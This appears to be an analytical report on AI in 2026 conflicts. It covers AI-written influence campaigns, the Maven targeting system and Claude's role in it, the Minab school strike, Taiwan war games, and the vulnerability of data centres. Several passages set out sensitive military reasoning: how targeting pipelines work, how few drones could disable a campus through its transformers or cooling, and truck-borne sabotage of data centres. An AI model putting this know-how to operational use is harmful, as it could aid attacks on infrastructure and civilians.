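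If the documents are accurate, GoLaxy could use DeepSeek's model and mainly needed data about people. Such data may be more valuable than the British experiments suggest. Personalisation had a small effect in them, but they only tested arguments adapted to people who had already agreed to talk. They didn't test whether a government could find the few people whose decisions matter most. An intelligence service that knew which Taiwanese officer was deeply in debt would probably gain more from that fact than from a better-written message.

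China has already used personal data in this way, publishing the names and identification numbers of nearly 20 Taiwanese officers it accused of spreading separatist propaganda. AI could help an agency search for such people, but the agency would still need to collect the records, however many chips it had.

### Campaigns that used ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a Russian campaign and an Iranian one that used ChatGPT. The Russians ran a supposed research organisation in Latin America, the Social Research Center, and used it mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the centre hired local people who apparently didn't know they worked for Russians. These hires produced much of its published research themselves.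 The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough that officials denied them.

The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI rated the campaign in Category 5 on a six-level scale of how far propaganda spreads, the highest rating it has given to a campaign it disrupted. The operators' reports may have exaggerated the campaign's success, as reports to superiors often do, but the official denials are better evidence that people noticed it.

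The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets. They also used AI to write large numbers of social media comments, but Antoniuk reports that these drew little attention. The articles ran in outlets that already had editors and readers, an advantage the comments lacked. This is only one campaign, but it suggests that access to a publication helps a propagandist more than posting a large number of messages.

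Two likely Chinese campaigns did worse. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts that used ChatGPT to produce material about American technology policy. Fake accounts posted cartoons and short comments on X and Facebook. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) places one campaign in Category 1, the lowest level, and reports little or no engagement with it. The operators chose an American model although good Chinese ones were available, and OpenAI doesn't know why.

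Russia's campaign spread further than the Chinese ones even though Russia has far less computing power. A Kremlin-aligned university estimates that Russian AI is as much as three to five years behind that of the United States and China, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. The Russians made up for this with local staff, a plausible organisation and an American company's chips. However, OpenAI can only see campaigns that use its own models, so it would miss any that ran on an open-weight model.

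### Did the strikes on Yandex silence Russian bots?

In October 2026 Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to the Russian technology company Yandex. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said on 12 October that there was less hate on social media afterwards "because there were fewer bots". If he is right, the strikes would be a rare example of an attack on computing that reduced propaganda.

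The most widely shared evidence was a graph from Cloudflare, a company that tracks internet traffic. It showed that automated traffic from Yandex's network had fallen to about 0.4% of its recent peak. But the graph didn't measure posts by fake accounts. Most of the traffic came from programs that visit websites to build Yandex's search index, as researchers explain in *Zelenskyy Says Yandex Strikes Crippled Pro-Kremlin Bots But Tech Experts Question Evidence* (Allnutt, 2026). Some other popular graphs compared an unfinished day with full days, according to *Ukraine hits Yandex data centers; Zelensky claims fewer bots, hate speech online* (i24NEWS, 2026).

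Two Ukrainian groups studied propaganda itself and reached different results. LetsData, a company that monitors disinformation, found that the Russia-linked networks it follows kept to their usual weekly pattern (Vivdych, 2026, *Russia-linked bot networks kept their weekly rhythm after drone strikes*). A November study by CAT-UA found that pro-Kremlin messages on three of the five topics it tracked fell on 8 and 11 October, the days when strikes stopped two of the data centres (Vivdych, 2026, *Did drone strikes on Yandex slow Russian bots?*).

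The fall could easily be a coincidence. If each topic were equally likely to rise or fall on any day, at least three of the five would fall on both days about 10% of the time, and more often if the topics tend to move together. The second date was also a Sunday, when the people who run such accounts may post less. LetsData's result therefore seems more convincing, though there could still have been a small, brief effect on networks it doesn't follow.

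Even a clear fall would not have shown how much AI compute matters to propaganda. The data centres housed Yandex's AI supercomputers but also ran ordinary cloud services, and a fake account needs only an ordinary server or a phone to post. By cutting off those servers, Ukraine could have stopped some accounts from posting while the models that wrote their posts kept running elsewhere. The Russians behind the Latin American campaign were using ChatGPT, so no strike on a Russian data centre could have destroyed the chips that generated their text.

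## Whether faster targeting wins wars

In the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, AI helped American forces choose targets much faster than they could strike them. The bombing did great damage and few Americans died, but in early December Iran was still hitting ships in the Strait of Hormuz, and Washington had not achieved its stated aims. Fast targeting would probably help less against China, because China could shoot down more of the drones that find targets and fighting it would deplete American missile stocks within days. But fast targeting could matter more in one respect, because sinking an invasion fleet would save Taiwan directly, whereas bombing Iran could achieve Washington's aims only if Iran's government gave in.

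### How the Maven Smart System works

Armed forces choose targets through a chain of offices. According to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*, a commander asks for options, and intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets and compile a list of places not to strike, such as schools. A specialist matches each target with a weapon, a lawyer advises on the consequences, planners turn the results into a war plan, and operations staff send orders to the units.

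Before Maven, officers moved information by hand between eight or nine computer systems. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the project, said staff spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. If software did all the collecting, the same staff could do about 33 times as much analysis.

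Maven puts most of this work on one screen:

1. The system gathers radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other reports. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it from 179 data sources in 2024.
2. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in pictures, draw a yellow box around each possible target. They also score their confidence in each one, according to Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace.
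3. A person checks the label.
4. The software ranks the aircraft, ships or ground units that could strike the target by time, distance and fuel.
5. An officer picks an option and either orders the strike or passes it up for approval.
6. After the strike, the software goes through damage reports and produces a new target list.

Anthropic's Claude model became part of this system in late 2024, and accounts of its role differ. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type and rank them by importance. Defense One reports that Claude doesn't recommend targets directly and works more like an interface to Maven's other parts, several of which are older than any language model. These accounts may differ less than they seem to, because if an officer asks for every missile battery within reach of a squadron, ranked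 by importance, the model can turn that request into a database search and write up the answer, which comes close to recommending a target. CSIS adds that language models can look for patterns across thousands of detections, which might reveal, for example, that the same trucks return to a shed every night.

The language model is the part of Maven that depends most on the leading AI companies, and it probably needs few chips. Even if it used a million tokens on every target, four chips that each produce 1,000 tokens a second could handle 340 targets a day, and about 60 chips could handle 5,000.

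Analysing images takes more computing. Maxar's chief technology officer told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through the pictures the company's satellites take in a day. Keeping up without software would take about 31,000 analysts. Maven has run short of computing power for this work. In August 2024 Vice Admiral Whitworth, whose agency then ran much of the programme, said that Maven had begun to slow down because its computing power was still at its 2017 level. The number of users had quadrupled within a year, according to ExecutiveGov (2025). The United States already had the world's largest stock of AI chips, but the chips in commercial data centres did not help Maven's users.

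### Claimed capacity and actual strikes

CSIS reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands CENTCOM, put the total at more than 5,500 on 11 March. Klare reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. These totals give the following averages.

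| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| Next 11 days, to 11 March | about 4,500 | about 410 |
| Next 26 days | about 7,500 | about 290 |
| All 38 days | over 13,000 | about 340 |

Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency have claimed a much higher capacity. They say computer vision raised the number of targets American forces could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and language models then raised it to 5,000. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, took these figures from WIRED's excerpt of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. At 5,000 a day, the whole campaign would have taken less than three days. The forces actually averaged about 7% of that rate, and even on the opening day they reached only about a fifth of it. The claim probably describes how many targets the software can process rather than how many the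 forces can hit.

The opening day is also weaker evidence of speed than it seems. Planners had time to build their database before the war, so many of the first 1,000 targets were probably in it long before the fighting began. After the first day, the daily rate fell by more than two-thirds.

### What set the pace

The number of aircraft is one limit on how many targets a force can hit. Suppose a force has 200 strike aircraft in the region, and each flies once a day and hits two targets per flight. Those aircraft can hit 400 targets a day, however many the software finds. These numbers are invented, but the result is close to the actual average. Ships can add missiles until they have to return to port to reload.

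Missiles also take far longer to build than to aim. Washington Examiner's *Trump halts Iran strikes, vows to renew bombing Thursday* (2026) reports that Trump said American forces fired 49 Tomahawk cruise missiles in the strikes of 10 June. Each Tomahawk takes about two years to build, and in most recent years the Pentagon has bought fewer than 100 new ones, so one day's strikes used at least half a year's purchases.

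Defending bases and allies also uses up interceptors. Cooper said that Iran launched more than 500 ballistic missiles and 2,000 drones in the early days of the war. If American and allied crews fired two interceptors at each ballistic missile, they used about 1,000. Lockheed Martin delivered about 620 of its newest Patriot interceptors in 2025, and would need about 19 months at that rate to replace 1,000. Other systems also intercepted missiles, so the number of Patriots used was probably lower. In January 2026 the company agreed to raise production to 2,000 a year under a seven-year plan.

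By July the shortage was affecting decisions. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, privately warned Trump that a lack of interceptors could make it harder to protect American forces and allies, according to Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026). Vice President JD Vance was also worried about munitions, according to a CNN report cited in Aris's *Vance, Caine warn Trump against Iran escalation as US pauses air strikes* (2026).

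American forces also ran low on targets worth hitting. On 11 March Trump said there was "practically nothing left to target", though American forces went on to hit about 7,500 more targets. In July, after two weeks of bombing around the Strait of Hormuz, Cooper advised stopping because few of the chosen targets were left.

Political choices left other targets standing. Cooper said that American forces had never struck 20% of the targets chosen for the original campaign. If the 13,000 targets struck were the other 80%, about 3,250 remained. Software that could process 5,000 targets a day would have processed those in less than a day. But Trump had agreed to a ceasefire in April, and striking them would have meant returning to full-scale war. None of these accounts gives slow targeting as a reason for stopping.

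### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. KEYT reports that Iranian state media put the death toll at 168 children and 14 adults. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) calls it the deadliest reported strike of the war.

The school stood next to an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been part of the base. A fence separated the two by 2016, but the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. CENTCOM used the agency's outdated information to set the coordinates for the strike, according to preliminary findings reported in KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. The school had an active website and appeared on Google Maps.

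Later reports suggest problems beyond one outdated record. Three sources told CNN that the military bypassed repeated warnings to re-check old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). An official quoted by KEYT said the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. CENTCOM received the inquiry's findings in April. In mid-October the Pentagon still planned to withhold its report until after the November midterm elections, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting.

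It is unclear whether AI helped select the school. Klare mentions an AI-generated target list but also cites officials who thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, argues that AI tools almost certainly helped prepare the strike, but that the mistake was human because people had failed to keep the data up to date.

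A better model given the same file would have selected the same building. But a model told to compare every target with recent pictures and public maps might well have found the school, and this would have taken little computing. At 100,000 tokens per target, 19 chips could check all 16,000 targets in a day.

Defense One concludes that the speed of targeting overwhelmed CENTCOM's ability to verify its data. That may be what happened, but the average pace didn't make the failure unavoidable. At 340 targets a day, about 43 people working eight-hour shifts could have spent an hour checking each target. At 5,000 a day, the same checks would take 625 people, so an armed force that really worked at the claimed capacity would be under much more pressure to skip them or leave them to software.

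### What the bombing achieved

The early results were good for the United States. Caine told reporters that by 10 March Iranian drone attacks had fallen by 83% and ballistic missile attacks by 90%. At least seven American troops had died by then. The bombing probably caused much of the decline in attacks, though Iran may also have been saving missiles for later. Iran could still strike in July, when its attacks killed at least three American service members in Jordan and one in Iraq, according to Fortune (2026).

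The two sides agreed to a ceasefire on 7 April, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, but Iran kept closing the Strait of Hormuz. The United States blockaded Iranian ports in mid-April, lifted the blockade in mid-June after signing an interim deal, and reimposed it in July as the deal broke down (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

Trump said at the start that he wanted to destroy Iran's nuclear weapons programme, end its ability to strike its neighbours, stop its support for allied militants and enable Iranians to overthrow their leaders. People Daily reports that he signed the June deal without achieving any of these aims.

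Fighting over the strait later reached its highest intensity since the summer, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Iran Strikes Ships and U.S. Drones in Hormuz* (2026). In the second half of November, Iranian drones and missiles hit at least 15 merchant ships leaving under American protection. American forces were intercepting around a dozen drones a day, or perhaps 190 over the period. If each ship took one hit, the defences stopped more than 90% of the attacks, but the rest still left some ships disabled and adrift.

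The United States has lost 69 drones in the war, according to International Business Times' *Iran Has Stepped Up Attacks in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026). On 4 December it lost an F-16 near the strait after "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft, according to PBS News' *F-16 crashed near Strait of Hormuz after ‘incorrect targeting’* (2026). Nothing so far indicates that AI caused the mistake. In early December Iran was holding to its demands for ending the war.

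The United States therefore had a large advantage in speed and a substantial one in battle, but at best a small one in the outcome. Shashank Joshi of The Economist, quoted in Defense One, sees "operational excellence" but no "causal mechanism" linking the targets to the war's aims. Iran has only a tiny fraction of America's AI compute, a much wider gap than the one between the United States and China, yet Iran's government did not give in.

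But this is one war, and its aims were ambitious for a campaign without an invading army. Air forces have rarely brought down a government by bombing alone. Faster targeting could look much more valuable in a war with an aim that bombing can achieve.

### How much of this was due to AI

American aircraft could operate over much of Iran because its air defences were weak. Israel had already damaged them in 2024 and 2025, and the White House said American forces struck more than 1,500 air-defence targets in 2026. With that freedom to operate, American aircraft would have done great damage even if targeting had been slower.

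The 2003 invasion of Iraq, long before Maven, offers a rough comparison. The American-led coalition struck 19,898 aim points in 30 days, according to the US Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom: By the Numbers* (2003). That is about 660 a day, nearly twice the average in Iran. But one target, such as an airfield, can contain many aim points. Almost four-fifths of the aim points in Iraq were also in attacks on ground forces, where aircrews often found the targets themselves, and the rest come to about 140 a day.

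The Iran campaign was either slower than the 2003 campaign or more than twice as fast, depending on what one counts. RUSI regards the pace in Iran as new for the United States, which may be right for targets that planners chose in advance. Neither count supports a tenfold increase in pace over a whole campaign.

AI's effect on staff numbers is easier to see. CSIS reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. The corps wasn't under enemy fire in these exercises, but even a much smaller saving would be useful. An army with enough trained people could also have done much of the same work without AI, though at greater cost.

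### Targeting against China

Maven depends on images from drones and satellites, and China could cut off many of them. Iran shot down dozens of American drones even after months of attacks on its air defences. China's defences are far denser and include modern fighters and long-range missiles on land and at sea, so slow drones probably wouldn't last long near its coast. Satellites would still collect many images unless China blinded or destroyed them. More computing can extract more detail from a blurred image, but it can't show where a missile launcher moved after the last drone was lost.

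In a war with China, American commanders would not face the shortage of targets they had in July. China has many more ships, aircraft, launchers and bases than Iran, and American forces would run out of missiles before they ran out of targets. A list of 5,000 targets a day would then be useful mainly for choosing the best few hundred.

China can also strike the places from which American forces would fight. Bases in Japan and Guam don't move, so the PLA could attack their runways, fuel tanks and parked aircraft without any advanced AI. It would have more need of fast targeting against aircraft carriers, which can travel 300 km in the ten hours after a satellite passes over. American forces would likewise know roughly where to look for Chinese transports, which would have to cross the Taiwan Strait, but mobile missile launchers in mainland China would be much harder to find.

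Small staffs could be more valuable in the Pacific than they were against Iran. A targeting cell of 20 people can work from a few vehicles and move every night, while one of 2,000 needs a large headquarters that Chinese missiles could destroy. AI may help a force more by letting it keep targeting while under attack than by saving minutes.

China could replace its losses faster than the United States in a long war. The US Navy has estimated that China's shipbuilding capacity is more than 200 times America's. Most of that capacity builds merchant ships, and a destroyer takes years to build in any country, but Chinese yards could repair damaged vessels and adapt civilian ones much faster than American yards.

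Washington's aim would be easier to achieve by destroying targets, though. To defeat an invasion, American and allied forces would have to sink enough transports to stop the PLA from landing troops and supplying them. Even if Beijing refused to make peace, its soldiers couldn't hold the island without ammunition and food. A blockade would be more like the fight over Hormuz, where Iran has kept much of the traffic away with drones and missiles despite facing a far stronger opponent. China could do the same to ships bound for Taiwan. Taiwan could also do it to Chinese transports, so a Chinese lead in AI would not necessarily make the crossing safe.

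### What happens in Taiwan war games

The best-known public war game of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan is CSIS's *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023). Its designers ran the game 24 times, with the invasion set in 2026. Players moved forces on a map of the western Pacific, and each turn covered three and a half days. The combat rules came from historical data and calculations of weapon performance.

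In most runs China failed to take Taiwan, but everyone paid heavily. These were typical losses after about three weeks.

| Country | Ships | Aircraft | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2 aircraft carriers and 10 to 20 other large warships | 200 to 400 | about 3,200 |
| Japan | 26 warships | over 100 | – |
| China | 138 major ships | 155 | about 10,000 |

Chinese missiles destroyed most of the American and Japanese aircraft on the ground. Faster American targeting would have saved some of them only if American forces had found the mobile launchers inside China and stopped them from firing.

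The American side used up its approximately 450 long-range anti-ship missiles within the first week. *Empty Bins in a Wartime Environment*, Seth Jones's report on missile production, adds that an anti-ship missile takes nearly two years to build, and that American players typically fired more than 5,000 long-range missiles of all kinds in three weeks. That is about 240 missiles a day. At one missile per target, striking targets at Maven's claimed capacity would use up three weeks' worth of missiles in a day.

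The designers changed several assumptions between runs, including how soon the United States joined the fight and what Japan allowed. When Taiwan fought alone, it lost. One of the most important assumptions was whether a missile designed for land targets could also hit ships, because the United States had thousands of these missiles and only a few hundred dedicated anti-ship missiles. Guidance that let the land-attack missiles hit ships would help far more than a faster way to assign the anti-ship missiles to targets.

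CSIS followed this with *Lights Out?* (2025), a game about a blockade that it ran 26 times. Taiwan's stocks of natural gas lasted about ten days and its coal about seven weeks, so it depended heavily on convoys getting through. Neither CSIS game gave one side better AI or more computing while keeping its other forces the same.

The Mitchell Institute's *The Need for Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Disruptive Air Warfare* (2024) came closer to the subject by giving American teams semi-autonomous drone aircraft in a simulated war with China. But a team with more drones has more aircraft as well as more AI, so the results can't measure the value of a compute lead.

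Better targeting might affect the CSIS invasion game by directing more missiles at transports. Suppose ten anti-ship missiles sink one ship, so that 450 missiles sink 45. If half of those ships are transports and the rest are escorts or less important vessels, China loses about 22 transports. If better software raises the share of transports to 80%, China loses 36. The additional losses could decide whether enough troops get ashore, even though the missiles run out on the same day.

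The PLA would try to hinder American targeting with decoys, jamming and civilian ferries that look alike on radar. American software would have to tell a loaded transport from an empty one, perhaps with a few satellite images and a weak radio signal. More computing could help by letting a model compare each ship with months of earlier images. But the task involves hundreds or perhaps a few thousand ships, so neither side would need a large part of its national compute. Good prewar images of Chinese ports and tests against realistic decoys would probably help more than another 100,000 chips.

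## Whether data centres can be kept running and connected in a war

Attacks in 2026 damaged data centres in the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain, Ukraine and Russia, and some customers permanently lost data. Most customers restored their services, and there is no public evidence that any of the attacks changed the fighting. In a war over Taiwan, the United States could probably keep most of its data centres running because it has many and they are far from China. Keeping its forces in the western Pacific connected to them would be harder, and China would be fighting much closer to its own data centres.

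### Iran's drones and Amazon

Amazon divides its cloud into regions, and each region into availability zones. A zone is one or more data centres with their own power supply. Zones in the same region are far enough apart that a fire or a power failure in one shouldn't stop another.

This arrangement works well against accidents, but an enemy can attack several zones at once. In early March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The drones damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the fire-suppression systems ruined more equipment. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military.

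Six months later, on 15 September, Amazon announced that it couldn't recover data stored only in one of its three Emirati zones. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that the whole Bahrain region was also effectively offline. Most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or copying data they could still reach. Amazon hasn't said how long this typically took. It gave no date for reopening, and the Emirates were considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

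None of these accounts reports a military effect. American forces kept striking hundreds of targets a day, so the loss of these data centres can't have stopped the campaign. It isn't publicly known whether American forces used the data centres. Secret targeting work would have run on separate, approved computers.

### Russia and Ukraine

In late September, Russian strikes damaged at least six Ukrainian data centres and equipment belonging to two large telecoms companies. One strike, on 23 September, cut off fixed-line internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv. *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports Moscow's claim that the data centres supported Ukraine's armed forces, but cites no evidence that the attacks weakened those forces. Ukraine had prepared for such losses. By mid-2022, its ministries, universities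 and companies had moved more than ten petabytes (10,000 terabytes) of data to foreign clouds, according to Kaluderovic.

Ukraine retaliated with drone strikes on Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. The drones hit a data centre in Sasovo on the night of 7 October, another in Kaluga on 9 October and a third in Vladimir that weekend. Sasovo and Vladimir shut down completely and Kaluga lost part of its equipment, according to *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026). The drones had hit half of Yandex's six data centres in less than a week. The three sites together have about 115 megawatts of capacity, a ninth as much as Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana.

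After Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centres, Russians couldn't reliably order taxis, read email or make payments. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) also lists problems at St Petersburg's Pulkovo airport and with blood sugar monitors used by people with diabetes. Later strikes hit a VKontakte server farm and a data centre belonging to Sber, the country's largest bank. Experts cited in Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) expected repairs to take months or years.

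Services came back much sooner. Yandex arranged for rival cloud companies to take in affected customers. By 29 October, three weeks after the first strike, it had restored the main functions of all its services, according to the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026). On 10 November, Yandex said it had recovered 97.16% of its cloud customers' data and couldn't recover the rest. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) estimates the loss at roughly 100,000 terabytes. Customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost nothing. In early December, the company said people could again open 99.99% of the files on its consumer storage service, Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026) reports.

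Experts estimate that replacing the damaged equipment would take about six months, but Yandex could restore its services in three weeks because they could run on other machines.

All three of Yandex's AI supercomputers were in the buildings that Ukraine hit. They run on Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia can't easily buy, so the Council on Foreign Relations expected the strikes to set back Russian AI. But Yandex announced on 26 October that the supercomputers were undamaged and that it had moved them, according to Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026). The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) reports that they weren't yet back online that day. If Yandex is telling the truth, Ukraine put the machines out of use for at least two weeks without destroying them.

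No published evidence shows that the strikes affected Russian forces, and President Zelenskyy's claim that they silenced Russian bots has little support. This doesn't prove there was no effect, since an army has good reason to hide such a problem. But Yandex mainly serves consumers and businesses, so these strikes are weak evidence of what would happen if an enemy hit the computers an army depends on for targeting.

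### Why large sites are hard to protect and replace

Data centres have historically averaged about 100,000 square feet, slightly more than a football pitch, but the newest AI sites are far larger. Stargate UAE, an AI campus that Iran has threatened, was originally planned to cover ten square miles. Sites this large are clearly visible in commercial satellite images and can't be moved. A site that draws a gigawatt of power also gives off about a gigawatt of heat, which infrared sensors can detect even if the roof is camouflaged.

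Air defences can stop most drones without protecting a site completely. Moscow has some of the heaviest air defences in Russia, yet Ukrainian drones reached an oil refinery in the city in June, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports. If defenders shoot down 95% of drones, an attacker that sends 100 can expect five to get through. Five small drones could shut down a large campus without destroying it, by hitting the transformers or the cooling equipment. Amazon's losses in the Gulf came partly from power failures and water damage.

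Replacing a data centre takes heavy equipment and building materials as well as chips. The Foreign Policy Research Institute estimates that a 100-megawatt AI data centre needs about 2,700 tons of copper, up to 200 tons of transformer steel and more than 50,000 tons of concrete and structural steel. The wait for a large transformer has in some cases grown from less than a year to more than four years, and only two American factories can build the largest kind. China makes over 70% of the world's transformer steel, so it could probably replace damaged transformers sooner than the United States could, at least while its factories were working.

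### What survives when a site is lost

The damage from losing a data centre depends on whether the owner needs its data, its models or its computing power.

Data is the easiest to protect. Suppose the owner of six sites stores copies of each file at different sites chosen at random, and an attacker then destroys everything at three of the six.

| Copies of each file | Share of files lost |
|---|---|
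| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 3 | 5% |

Yandex lost less than 3% of its customers' data, probably because much of the equipment in the damaged buildings survived and many customers had backups. It has since made backups the default and opened what it calls "secret availability zones", according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. Secrecy might protect a few ordinary server rooms, but it wouldn't do much to protect a gigawatt campus.

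Trained models are also easy to copy. The 70-billion-parameter model that a PLA laboratory wanted to use takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive, so a strike on a single data centre could not destroy a model that was backed up elsewhere.

Lost computing power can't be restored from a copy, but spare capacity at other sites can replace it. If six equal sites each run at 60% of capacity and three are lost, the remaining three can do five-sixths of the total work. If the sites run at 90%, the remaining three can do only a little more than half. Owners keep their AI chips busy because the chips are scarce, so losing a large AI site would leave much work undone.

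If a war destroyed some of a country's data centres, the government could decide whose computing work to cut. Suppose the armed forces need 1% of the country's chips. If an enemy destroyed half the country's chips, there would still be 50 times as many as the armed forces need, and most of the loss would fall on companies and consumers. But the armed forces could only move their work to other data centres if engineers had already approved those sites for secret work and tested the software there. Otherwise the surviving chips might be useless to the military for months.

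Spreading data centres across many sites protects training less, because one strike on the site where a model was being trained could stop the whole run. The developer could resume from a saved copy of the half-trained model, but only if another site had enough chips. The strike could therefore delay the next model by weeks or months, while the current one kept working.

### American, Chinese and Gulf sites

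China would have to destroy most American AI computing capacity to erase the American lead. The United States had about 12.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and China had about 2 million. To make the totals equal, China would have to destroy 10.3 million without losing any chips of its own. That is equivalent to ten sites as large as Colossus 2, but most American sites are much smaller, so China would probably have to destroy dozens at least.

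Those sites are also more than 10,000 km from China. Its long-range ballistic missiles can reach them, but those missiles are part of its nuclear force. Submarines could fire conventional cruise missiles from the Pacific, though they would have to get close to the American coast, and most of the largest sites are far inland. China might do better with sabotage. In June 2025, Ukraine hid drones in trucks, drove them into Russia and attacked bombers at air bases thousands of kilometres from the front. A few people with a truck could attack a data centre in Indiana the same way, though probably not dozens of sites before the police and the National Guard responded.

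Power cuts are a more plausible danger. FPRI points out that the Pentagon's cloud systems depend on the same commercial grid as private companies, and the Chinese hackers of Volt Typhoon had already broken into American energy companies. Many data centres have generators and fuel for a day or so, enough to outlast the six-hour blackout that Russian hackers caused in Ukraine in 2015, but not the longer outages that destroyed transformers could cause. Russian strikes have destroyed about nine gigawatts of Ukraine's generating capacity, roughly half of its pre-war total. Nine gigawatts is less than 1% of the capacity of either the United States or China, and neither country could do proportional damage to the other with conventional weapons.

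A country can also lose the use of a data centre without being attacked. In October 2025, a fault at an Amazon site in northern Virginia disrupted banks, logistics companies and government offices, and FPRI counts more than 6.5 million website outages. The servers were still there, but too many customers had come to depend on one place. In a war, software failures would therefore be a concern as well as missiles.

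Chinese data centres are closer to the likely fighting than American ones. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is within reach of a Tomahawk fired from the Yellow Sea, and American bombers could fire cruise missiles at the data centres near the coast from farther away. But American forces would be short of missiles, as they were in the CSIS war game of an invasion of Taiwan. If it took 20 missiles to disable a large data centre and ten to sink a ship, the missiles used on each data centre could have sunk two ships instead. Losing the computing might not affect the landing, since the PLA would already have its plans and its trained models.

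The Horinger site has the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips, about 4% of China's estimated computing power, so destroying it would leave almost all of that power intact. However, China could have larger sites that outsiders haven't counted.

The Gulf sites are the most exposed, because Iran can reach them with cheap drones. Microsoft, Oracle and Google also have data centres there. In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centres and their undersea cables would be targets if full-scale fighting resumed. The Stargate UAE project is reportedly under review. Losing every Gulf site would hardly change the present American lead, since American companies keep most of their chips in the United States. The loss would matter more if the companies built their next generation of large sites in the Gulf.

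Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek (2026), in *When the Cloud Becomes a Target*, recommend spreading data centres over more places and protecting them the way governments protect other critical infrastructure. Kaluderovic also proposes a "strategic compute reserve", a stock of computers that the United States would maintain but keep switched off until a crisis. Because chips improve quickly, a reserve of new ones would lose much of its value every year. A cheaper reserve could use chips that companies were about to retire, since older chips can still run trained models.

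### The risk of escalation

A government that attacked data centres on its enemy's home soil would risk widening the war. American radars can detect a ballistic missile coming from China, but not whether its warhead is nuclear or ordinary, and the president might have less than half an hour to decide how to respond. Cruise missiles and drones would be less alarming, but the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy review listed major attacks on American civilian infrastructure among the events that could lead the United States to consider using nuclear weapons.

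The attacker also couldn't know everything a data centre did. A building that ran a targeting system might also run a hospital's records, or a network that the enemy's leaders needed to control their nuclear forces. If the attacker struck that network, the enemy might believe that a worse attack was coming.

The enemy could also retaliate against the attacker's data centres. Ukraine first hit Yandex two weeks after Russia's strike of 23 September, and Zelenskyy called it a response to attacks on Ukrainian data centres. Russia and Ukraine were already fighting on each other's territory, so fear of starting a war did not hold either side back. The United States and China might try to keep a war over Taiwan away from their own cities, and a strike on a data centre in either country would make that much harder. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers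 overseas* suggests that adversaries may attack overseas sites to harm a rival. An overseas site would be a more tempting target than one in Virginia, because attacking it would be less likely to bring retaliation against the attacker's homeland.

In the first weeks of a war over Taiwan, the United States and China would both have more urgent targets than data centres, although some strategists have proposed striking them to stop a rival from developing more powerful AI. For China, cutting the links between American forces and their data centres would be cheaper and less dangerous than bombing the data centres.

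### Four layers of computing

Kaluderovic's four layers of wartime computing differ in how much they depend on a working connection.

| Where the computing happens | Main work | If the connection fails |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centres in safe countries | Training models, finding patterns in long-term intelligence | The front can no longer use them |
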